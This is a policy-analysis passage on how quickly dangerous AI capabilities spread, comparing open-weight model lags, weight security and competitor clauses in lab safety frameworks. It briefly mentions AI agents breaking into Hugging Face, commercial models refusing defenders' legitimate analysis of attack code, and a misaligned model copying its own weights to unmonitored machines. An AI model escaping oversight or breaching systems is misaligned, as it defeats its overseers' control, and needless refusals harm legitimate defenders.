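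The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements and that developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all of these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and some design their own chips. They also publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. All of this widens the lead, but the lead narrows when performance nears a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then a richer laboratory has had little to gain from spending more on the problem.

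Leading developers also don't reach every capability first. AlphaFold, a specialized model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3, which appeared the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. The cost of training such tools is a low barrier from the start.

### How fast training gets cheaper

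The speed of the access effect depends on how quickly f improves, and estimates differ. The rate for chips is less controversial. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. For training methods, they cite two estimates, both for image-classification programs. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell by 97.7% by 2019, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the required compute halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year.

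Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, roughly what GPT-4 reportedly cost. The calculation below applies each estimate over two years.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from better methods | 2.9 times | 6.3 times |
| Gain from cheaper chips | 2 times | 2 times |
| Combined gain | 5.9 times | 12.7 times |
| Cost after two years | $17 million | $8 million |

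Actual prices partly support this range. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a slightly faster fall than the high estimate implies. But Mosaic's figure is its own claim about one model, and image classification is a much narrower task than those current language models perform. Current models also get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, which may improve at a different rate.

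A developer who learns none of the new methods benefits only from cheaper chips and would still pay $50 million after two years. Research secrets therefore matter a great deal in this calculation, if laboratories can keep them.

The same rates roughly indicate how far a poorer developer should trail a richer one. Improvements in methods and chips together multiply efficiency by 2.4 a year on the low estimate and 3.6 on the high one. A developer that spends half as much as the leader has to wait for efficiency to double, which takes 6.5 to 9.5 months. One that spends a hundredth as much has to wait roughly 3.5 to 5 years.

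### More actors at a lower price

Falling costs also increase demand for the capability. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models each actor as weighing what an AI capability is worth to it against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to go ahead, which widens the gap that the authorities have to police between private demand and the access they are prepared to tolerate.

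Suppose, for illustration, that three organizations value the $100 million capability at more than its price, and that the authorities accept all three. Another nine value it at between $17 million and $100 million, and 18 more at between $8 million and $17 million. After two years, the authorities have nine organizations to stop if costs fell at the low rate and 27 if they fell at the high rate. If monitoring each one costs $2 million a year, the annual cost rises from nothing to $18 million or $54 million. The rules haven't changed, which illustrates Sytsma's point that controls can weaken without a change in policy.

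Raising the cost of acquisition, for example through export controls or rules on cloud access, mainly deters actors for whom the purchase was barely worthwhile. A rule that adds $10 million to a price of $17 million deters an organization that values the capability at $20 million, but not one that values it at $200 million. The deterrent effect also fades as training becomes more efficient. At the efficiency rates above, a rule that doubled the cost of training would delay a given buyer by six and a half to nine and a half months, by which time the price would have fallen back to its original level.

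For this reason Sytsma treats such tools as a way to delay the spread of a capability and doubts that they can contain it permanently. Authorities can extend the delay by investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. For instance, checking the sales of a few chip suppliers may cost little more with 27 unwanted buyers than with nine, whereas investigating each buyer separately costs three times as much. Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so falling costs make a regime harder to sustain but do not guarantee its collapse. The report recommends using the delay to build safeguards and defenses, especially around what an attacker needs besides the model.

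The framework is deliberately simplified, and it would be hard to apply with real numbers. Few organizations reveal what a dangerous capability is worth to them, and those that authorities most want to stop have the most reason to hide it. The price of acquiring the capability can also drop suddenly. If one developer trains a model and publishes the weights, everyone else pays only for the machines to run it.

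### Measured lags for open-weight models

Evaluators can measure how quickly comparable systems become available by testing each new open-weight model against earlier closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's estimates since 2025. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States have tested individual models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a second open-weight model.

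| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, on average | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January, on average | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
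| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI named the American models that performed most like GLM-5.2, and the table shows how many months earlier they were released. All of these lags are between public releases. A laboratory may have used a closed model internally for some time before releasing it, so the lag since the capability first existed can be longer.

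Epoch AI's general figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. The average gap between open and closed models is four months and 8 points. The gap in points is measured against the best closed model available on the same day, and the gap in months is the time since closed models reached the open model's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but by April OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 157.7. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI three days later.

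CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

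The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro was two months behind American models according to DeepSeek's own test results, but eight months behind according to CAISI. It scored 96% or 97% in three high-school mathematics competitions, close to GPT-5.5, but scores on these tests are now too near the maximum to separate good models from better ones. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are harder to game because developers cannot prepare their models for problems they have never seen.

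CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. Its choice of tests still deserves scrutiny, because CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead.

AISI tested cyber capability with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at difficulty levels from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. In one, The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI could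 not tell whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to keep to a plan over a long attack. AISI has tested fewer networks than short tasks and considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI measured cyber lags of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025, and its 2026 result is shorter. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly in the meantime, and its later cyber estimate for GLM-5.3 is at the long end of AISI's range. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier closed models' scores. On December 3 he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

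Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* is less favorable to the same Moonshot model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the Chinese lag will reach as much as nine months because of tighter rules on rented chips and better defenses against distillation. The 18-point gap is compatible with Raschka's 93 days, since a model can be close to the leading models of three months ago and far below today's if the leaders have recently improved a lot.

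The measured lags are shorter than one would expect from training compute alone. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored slightly below GPT-5. Its estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. Even at the higher rate of improvement in training methods, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only about 1.5 over that period. Distillation, faster recent progress, or a focus on skills that benchmarks measure may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio may be well below 11.

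Users who cannot buy or rent the hardware to run the largest open-weight models wait longer for a comparable system. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched leading models within a year. A company that can rent servers may therefore wait about four months, and a hobbyist with a gaming computer up to a year.

### From benchmark scores to dangerous use

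A lag in benchmark scores is a poor guide to when a model becomes useful for an attack, partly because an average can hide how a model does on the step that matters most. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, the browser test on which GLM-5.3 later came close to Mythos Preview. The test gives credit for partial progress, from triggering a known flaw to running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the final stage in 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in an average of 20. Kimi K3's higher score would therefore have meant little to an attacker who needed to take over a browser. Yet GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced the following month, did reach the final stage, and the average score had been little help in predicting how soon an open-weight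 model would do so.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, an attack exercise on a simulated network, once in ten attempts, while two leading closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself when directed to and given initial access. But the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The simulated network has no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders made sure that a path to the goal existed. A criminal group may face a network without such a path, or lose access after its first clumsy attempt.

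The tests understate the danger in other ways. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker would, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. An attacker with a cheap model can also afford to keep trying. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI calculated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, provided the failed attempts go unnoticed.

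The comparison with closed models can also mislead, because CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, while ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. If those safeguards block a criminal's requests, the best system the criminal can use may already be an open-weight one, even if it is months behind the closed models in tests.

AISI cautions that its cyber tests support no conclusions about other capabilities. For biology, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answers sensitive questions, but did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, and in more detail. This result reflects the models' safeguards and cannot be used to estimate how far GLM-5.2 lags in the ability to help someone make a weapon.

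A system that lags the leading ones by several months can still be dangerous. When a software maker fixes a security flaw, the corrected code is sometimes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, one such lagging system, had turned fixes of this kind for the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed one click from the victim. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

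## How much risk containment removes

An attacker who can download GLM-5.3 has little reason to break into a laboratory for a model of similar strength. Containment delays an attacker only while theft is the quickest way to get the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) similarly argues that declining to publish a model's weights delays only actors who have no other way to get a comparable model.

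A simple calculation shows how much this matters. It is an illustration, and all of its inputs are invented. A hostile group wants a capability that a laboratory has just developed. The group can breach the laboratory, or it can wait L months until a comparable system is available elsewhere. It breaches the laboratory at a rate of h per month, so h = 0.05 means roughly a one-in-twenty chance each month. The chance that it still has not succeeded after t months is e^(−ht). Adding up those chances from month 0 to month L gives the expected delay:

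∫₀ᴸ e^(−ht) dt = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

Now let better containment cut h tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005.

| Lag (L) | Expected delay, h = 0.05 | Expected delay, h = 0.005 | Gain from containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.63 months | 3.96 months | About ten days |
| 18 months | 11.87 months | 17.21 months | About 5.3 months |

The improvement in security is the same in both rows, but it delays the group about 16 times as long in the second. With a four-month lag, the group has only an 18% chance of breaking into even the poorly guarded laboratory before theft becomes unnecessary, and a successful theft saves it only about two months on average. With an 18-month lag, the chance rises to 59% and the average saving to about ten months. Because a longer lag makes theft both more likely and more useful, doubling the lag from four months to eight raises the added delay from ten days to about 38.

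The lag also limits how long security can delay the group. A laboratory that nobody could breach would delay the group by exactly L months. If L is four, that is 11 days longer than the delay from the poorly guarded laboratory. Several measured lags for open-weight models are close to four months.

### Why the two kinds of control strengthen each other

If acquisition control lengthens the lag, L, from four months to 18, the poorly guarded laboratory's secret lasts 8.2 months longer and the well-guarded one's lasts 13.3 months longer. Improving both security and acquisition control adds 13.6 months, five months more than the sum of their separate effects. The two controls are therefore complements, meaning that each adds more time when the other is strong.

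An extra month of lag helps only if the group has not already stolen from the laboratory. After 18 months, the chance that it has not is 41% with weak security and 91% with strong security. A government that keeps chips from a rival developer but secures its own laboratories poorly therefore gets less than half the benefit from the last month of lag that it would get with strong security. A laboratory that spends heavily on security while someone else publishes a comparable model gets even less for its money.

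With these inputs, acquisition control alone gains eight months and containment alone gains ten days. This comparison leaves out cost and feasibility. A laboratory can decide on its own to guard its servers, but an 18-month lag would require cooperation from many companies and governments, including some that want a short lag.

The fixed lag is also a simplification, because nobody knows in advance when a rival will publish. Commey treats each route to a capability (theft, distillation, a foreign release and so on) as arriving at random at its own rate, and adds the rates together. If substitutes arrive after L months on average, the expected delay is 1 / (h + 1/L). Containment gains 18 days when the average lag is four months, and seven months when it is 18 months. These gains are somewhat larger than with a fixed lag because some substitutes arrive late, but the gap between the two cases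 remains.

### A theft can end the wait for everyone

The formula covers one group that steals for its own use, but a thief can also publish what it takes. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that the weights of Meta's original Llama model leaked in March 2023. People who could never have broken into Meta could then use them. Commey's model excludes such common shocks, in which one event changes the delay for every actor at once.

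For a hobbyist with no hacking skill, h should therefore be the rate at which anyone steals the weights and releases them. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, an informal post on why people might steal weights, suggests that activists could publish a stolen model on principle. Banerjee thinks a state would probably keep the model to itself, because publishing it would harm its diplomatic relations and the developer could prove the theft, for example with a hidden passphrase that only its own model responds to. Where publication is a real danger, containment protects many people from many possible attackers, but only until the lag runs out.

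Nobody outside the laboratories and the intelligence services can say what h is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. That record is compatible with a low rate of theft, but also with thefts by states that nobody noticed or that the victim kept quiet.

### When the substitute is worse

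The calculation also assumes that the substitute is as dangerous as the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are, on average, more capable than open-weight ones, so the substitute is often less dangerous. Suppose a downloadable model can do 60% of the harm after four months, while the remaining 40% depends on abilities that other sources take 18 months to match. Containment then gains the weighted average of the two rows in the table, which is equivalent to 2.3 months without the full capability. The ten-day figure is right only for a task on which the substitute has caught up. This is nearly the case for GLM-5.3 and browser attacks, but much less so for the models that broke through AISI's harder network in December.

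### When the attacker lacks something else

Some groups cannot run a model as soon as its weights are published. Commey notes that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, 11 days after announcing the model, but recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. A small group without such machines therefore faces a longer lag than the measured one. Theft would not remove this obstacle, because a stolen model of the same size would need the same machines.

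Containment may not delay an attack by a group that also lacks skills or materials. If the group needs a year to obtain laboratory equipment and can look for a model in the meantime, a four-month lag means it will always have the model before it has the equipment, so containment does not delay the attack. With an 18-month lag, the tenfold improvement in security would still delay the attack by 2.7 months.

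### What defenders do with the time

Extra time reduces harm mainly if someone uses it to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparing can mean training power grid operators, building AI-based security tools into common software or stockpiling protective equipment.

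Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time. If they complete their work at a rate of μ per month, the chance that they do so before both a breach and the end of the lag is

μ / (μ + h) × (1 − e^(−(μ + h)L))

The table applies it to the same invented laboratory, with defenders who need six months on average (μ = 1/6).

| Lag | Chance that defenders finish first, h = 0.05 | The same, h = 0.005 |
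|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 45% | 48% |
| 18 months | 75% | 93% |

With the short lag, tenfold better security adds about three percentage points to the defenders' chance of finishing first. Halving their average time to three months, without changing security, raises that chance from 45% to 68%. A laboratory that can't do much about the lag may therefore do more good by helping software makers fix flaws quickly than by further improving its own security. Delay can also help very little if defenders are slow enough. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, so even an unlimited head start gives the defenders only a one-in-nine chance of finishing first.

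Restrictions can hinder defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first turned to commercial hosted models, which refused to process the real attack code in the records. They completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Those refusals came from safeguards, not laboratory security, but a laboratory that withholds a model altogether handicaps every defender it leaves out in the same way. Commey shows that restriction can give sophisticated attackers an advantage when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

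Nobody knows whether real defenders are fast enough. On July 14, 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes vulnerabilities found with AI to the operators of critical systems. It said work had begun but gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time from access to working protection and the time capable adversaries need to find a substitute by any route. Until someone measures them, the inputs will remain invented.

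### Accidents add up across laboratories

The risk of an accident such as the breach of Hugging Face depends on how many laboratories run dangerous tests and how carefully each one works. The lag does not affect this risk, because an accident can happen without anyone stealing or buying the technology. In a second illustration, again with invented inputs, ten laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

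| Who improves containment tenfold | Chance of at least one serious accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.3% |
| One laboratory | 16.8% |
| All ten | 2.0% |

One careful laboratory removes only about a twelfth of the total risk. But if each accident does separate damage, as the 2026 escapes did, that laboratory prevents the same expected number of accidents whatever the other nine do. By contrast, an effort to deny attackers a capability can be wasted once that capability is free to download.

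The result changes if a single accident could be catastrophic for everyone. The relevant risk is then the chance of at least one accident, and careless competitors reduce the value of one laboratory's care. If the other nine each had a 20% chance of such an accident, the careful laboratory's improvement would lower the overall risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, because one of the others would probably cause the disaster anyway.

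Acquisition control affects this calculation by limiting the number of laboratories. If 30 developers each have a 2% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident rises to 45%. Pilz and colleagues raise this concern about models that nobody can control. Even if the leading developers recognize the danger and refuse to deploy such a model, cheaper training lets more developers build one, which increases the risk that somebody eventually deploys it. However, the calculation treats all developers as equally dangerous, and most newcomers would have weaker models than the leaders.

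### The case that containment alone achieves little

One company's precautions do not bind other companies that later reach the same capability. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, calls this "the adoption problem". Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, was writing just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help ordinary people make biological weapons, and reported more than 100 security controls to protect the model. But DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after o1's preview, and no law required DeepSeek or anyone else to copy Anthropic's precautions. Adler concludes that the major powers need to agree on "mutual containment", because reaching a dangerous capability first does not stop others from reaching it.

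Denying others a fixed capability also gets harder over time. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems of the day from policies aimed at a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The first kind can focus on a few enormous computing clusters, but the second has to cover more and more people as the ability gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply. It recommends that societies reduce the harm AI causes at any given level of spread, while also trying to limit the spread.

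The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that restricting AI can gain "at most a few months". Controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They add that restriction depends on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could make it ineffective overnight and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. They would rather invest in resilience, such as security testing for schools and hospitals.

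Their estimate of the delay is a little too low for some systems, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. They may also underrate how much the shortage of chips limits developers, at least those who want to train a leading model themselves. But their argument is strong on the narrower question of weight security. A state that already has a comparable model loses nothing when an American laboratory improves its security, and Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much while open models are only a couple of months behind.

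### The case that it still matters

Pilz and colleagues infer that oversight of a few large developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, because the biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first. When a capability is new, outsiders have no substitute for it, and the laboratory's security is the main thing that keeps them from getting it. An unreleased model may be ahead of outsiders by more than the measured lags, so stealing it would save them more time.

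Unequal risks also make the leaders' containment more valuable in the accident calculation. If one leading laboratory has a 10% chance of a serious accident and nine others have 1% each, the chance of at least one accident is 17.8%. If the leading laboratory cuts its own risk to 1%, the combined chance falls by nearly half, to 9.6%, even if the others change nothing.

A stolen model could also help the thief develop the next one sooner. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research. A model that made research five times as fast could let a lagging country catch up with the leader or overtake it. The formula at the start leaves out this effect because it includes only the delay to one capability. A theft that gave a rival ten days' use of an ordinary chatbot would matter little, but the same access to a system that does much of a laboratory's research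 could matter a great deal, particularly if the thief keeps using the weights afterward.

Even critics of long-term restriction see some value in warning time. Toner supports the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months before open equivalents appear, and opposes only the hope of denying access indefinitely. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that testing models before release could help defenders prepare. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a dangerous capability spreads the "critical period" and want leading developers to share what they know with governments during it. If a laboratory's weights are stolen or leaked in the first week, everyone loses most of that time to prepare.

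Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defenders can make good use of a delay where attack is much easier than defense, as they believe it is with biological weapons. They expect developers to publish highly capable models by default, and they want governments to build the means to halt advanced AI development worldwide. If they are right about biology, a delay of a few months leads to fewer cures and vaccines than its supporters hope, but it still postpones any attack by those months and gives governments some time to agree on stronger controls.

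One reason weights might leave a laboratory, according to Banerjee, is that a model whose aims differ from its developer's could copy itself to machines that nobody monitors. Containment has no substitute in this case. The escape would be no less harmful if a weaker or equally strong model were already public.

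## Company safety rules that depend on what competitors do

Each laboratory decides how much to spend on containment and safeguards, and several leading ones base that decision partly on what their competitors do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets out how the company and its laboratory Google DeepMind handle severe risks from AI. Google writes that some of its measures will reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

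### How Google weighs other models

Google tests new models against Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could, without precautions, contribute to severe harm. The misuse thresholds cover cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI, so its model can reach a threshold even if a competitor's model is already as dangerous.

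Google considers competitors at the next step, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before it releases a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model and how often people have attempted such misuse. It also considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. If an equally capable model with few safeguards is already available, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little to the existing risk. Google might therefore hold back a model that nobody else could match, but release the same model with the same safeguards once a competitor had released a less protected equivalent.

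Google's rules for security against theft also depend on what competitors do. Google recommends one of RAND's security levels for each threshold, but it may use a lower level if its protection is at least as strong as what others give similar models. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, it recommends SL4, the second-highest level. It stresses that the whole field has to adopt this level, and expects its recommended levels to be "of limited social utility" otherwise.

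Google does not apply this reasoning everywhere. It leaves other companies' models off its list of considerations when it judges safeguards for models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has had a clause on competitors since its second version, dated April 15, 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research institute GovAI, reprint the clause. It applies when another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger ratings, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that capability if it

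- rigorously confirms that this has happened,
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- announces the change publicly,
- stays more protective than the other developer, and
- shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than Google's, which include no promise to announce that a comparison with a competitor has led to weaker protection. OpenAI's conditions may also change. On August 18, 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 announcement. On November 5, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical"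 under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI has meanwhile taken burdensome precautions without waiting for others. Constantin reports that new monitoring, which samples every token to catch dangerous activity within 30 minutes, adds about 20% to computing needs. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company trains its leading models without live internet access, requires a safety review before each new stage of use, and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

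OpenAI wants the rest of the industry to adopt common international standards for evidence and safeguards, covering both open and closed models. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI expects such standards to help solve collective action problems, in which each company would take a precaution if the others did but hesitates to go first.

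### Anthropic's two lists

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable absolute level whatever other developers did. But from October 2024, an exception allowed it to lower safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that approach with one that separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The July 8 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), keeps this structure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some of those recommendations had been commitments Anthropic made on its own in the earlier policy.

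The lists differ little for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to keep at least its current protections, called ASL-3, which include classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and security measures. It expects these to satisfy its recommendation for the industry.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises on its own is much larger for models that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that the models will not make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether those users buy access or steal the weights. That would probably require security around SL4. On its own, Anthropic promises ambitious security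 research, thorough logging and analysis of its internal AI development, tests of its models' alignment, and published risk reports that outside experts review, but it does not promise to reach SL4.

An appendix makes some of Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong safety case or loses its significant lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution and the burden of matching it is one Anthropic could bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

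These promises do not cover the important case of a close competitor with weak protections. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not committed to doing so. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because others would create the danger anyway, it must publish how its models and precautions compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must both approve the risk report.

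| | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a lax competitor | Makes a release or a lower security level easier to accept | Allows weaker safeguards under five conditions | Removes the promise to delay, though not the option |
| Effect of a careful competitor | None specified | None specified | Anthropic must match it, in some cases before going ahead |
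| Must the company disclose the comparison? | No specific promise | Yes | Yes, if total risk is high and the comparison helps justify going ahead |

### The case for looking at competitors

If a criminal knows of two models that would give the same help with a cyberattack and can switch freely between them, only the weaker safeguards matter. The stricter safeguards don't stop the attack, but they do turn away security researchers with legitimate requests, as Hugging Face's staff found in July. The company might do more good by using the money and engineers on another danger. The argument is even stronger for weight security, since protecting a model's weights removes less risk when a comparable system is easy to get.

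Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It says this situation has not yet arisen. A company that lost customers by pausing would also have less money for security and less influence on regulators.

There is also a case for putting such an exception in writing. These policies are voluntary, so a company under pressure could simply drop a promise. A written exception such as OpenAI's at least obliges the company to announce what it is doing and gives outsiders conditions to check.

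The argument about leadership is weaker than the one about the criminal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, himself accepts that a company can raise standards from second place. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. For this to work, a company has to be an attractive employer, but it does not need the most capable model.

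### Three judgements a company must get right

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks of this kind. Williams and colleagues found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk measured against competitors. Some of the texts they studied are now out of date, but their main criticism still applies. A company that wants to lower its safeguards without adding risk must get three judgements right.

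A company that overestimates a competitor's model will relax its own safeguards without good reason. Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Developers' published results may be incomplete, flattering or based on different tests. The gap between DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of how far V4 Pro lags suggests how large such errors can be.

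It is hard for a company to tell whether a competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own. Companies keep some safeguards secret, partly so that attackers cannot study them. An outsider who sends test requests can see what the model refuses, but not whether staff review suspicious accounts or what the developer removed from the training data. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different methods. Comparing safeguards is much easier for a published model, which anyone can download and test.

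To judge whether weaker safeguards would leave total risk unchanged, the company has to decide how much extra risk counts as "meaningful" and which measures it can relax without exceeding that amount. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks do not explain how companies make any of these judgements. Competition also biases these judgements, since a company that wants to release a model sooner has a reason to underrate its competitor's safeguards and overrate its own.

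### Where the justification fails

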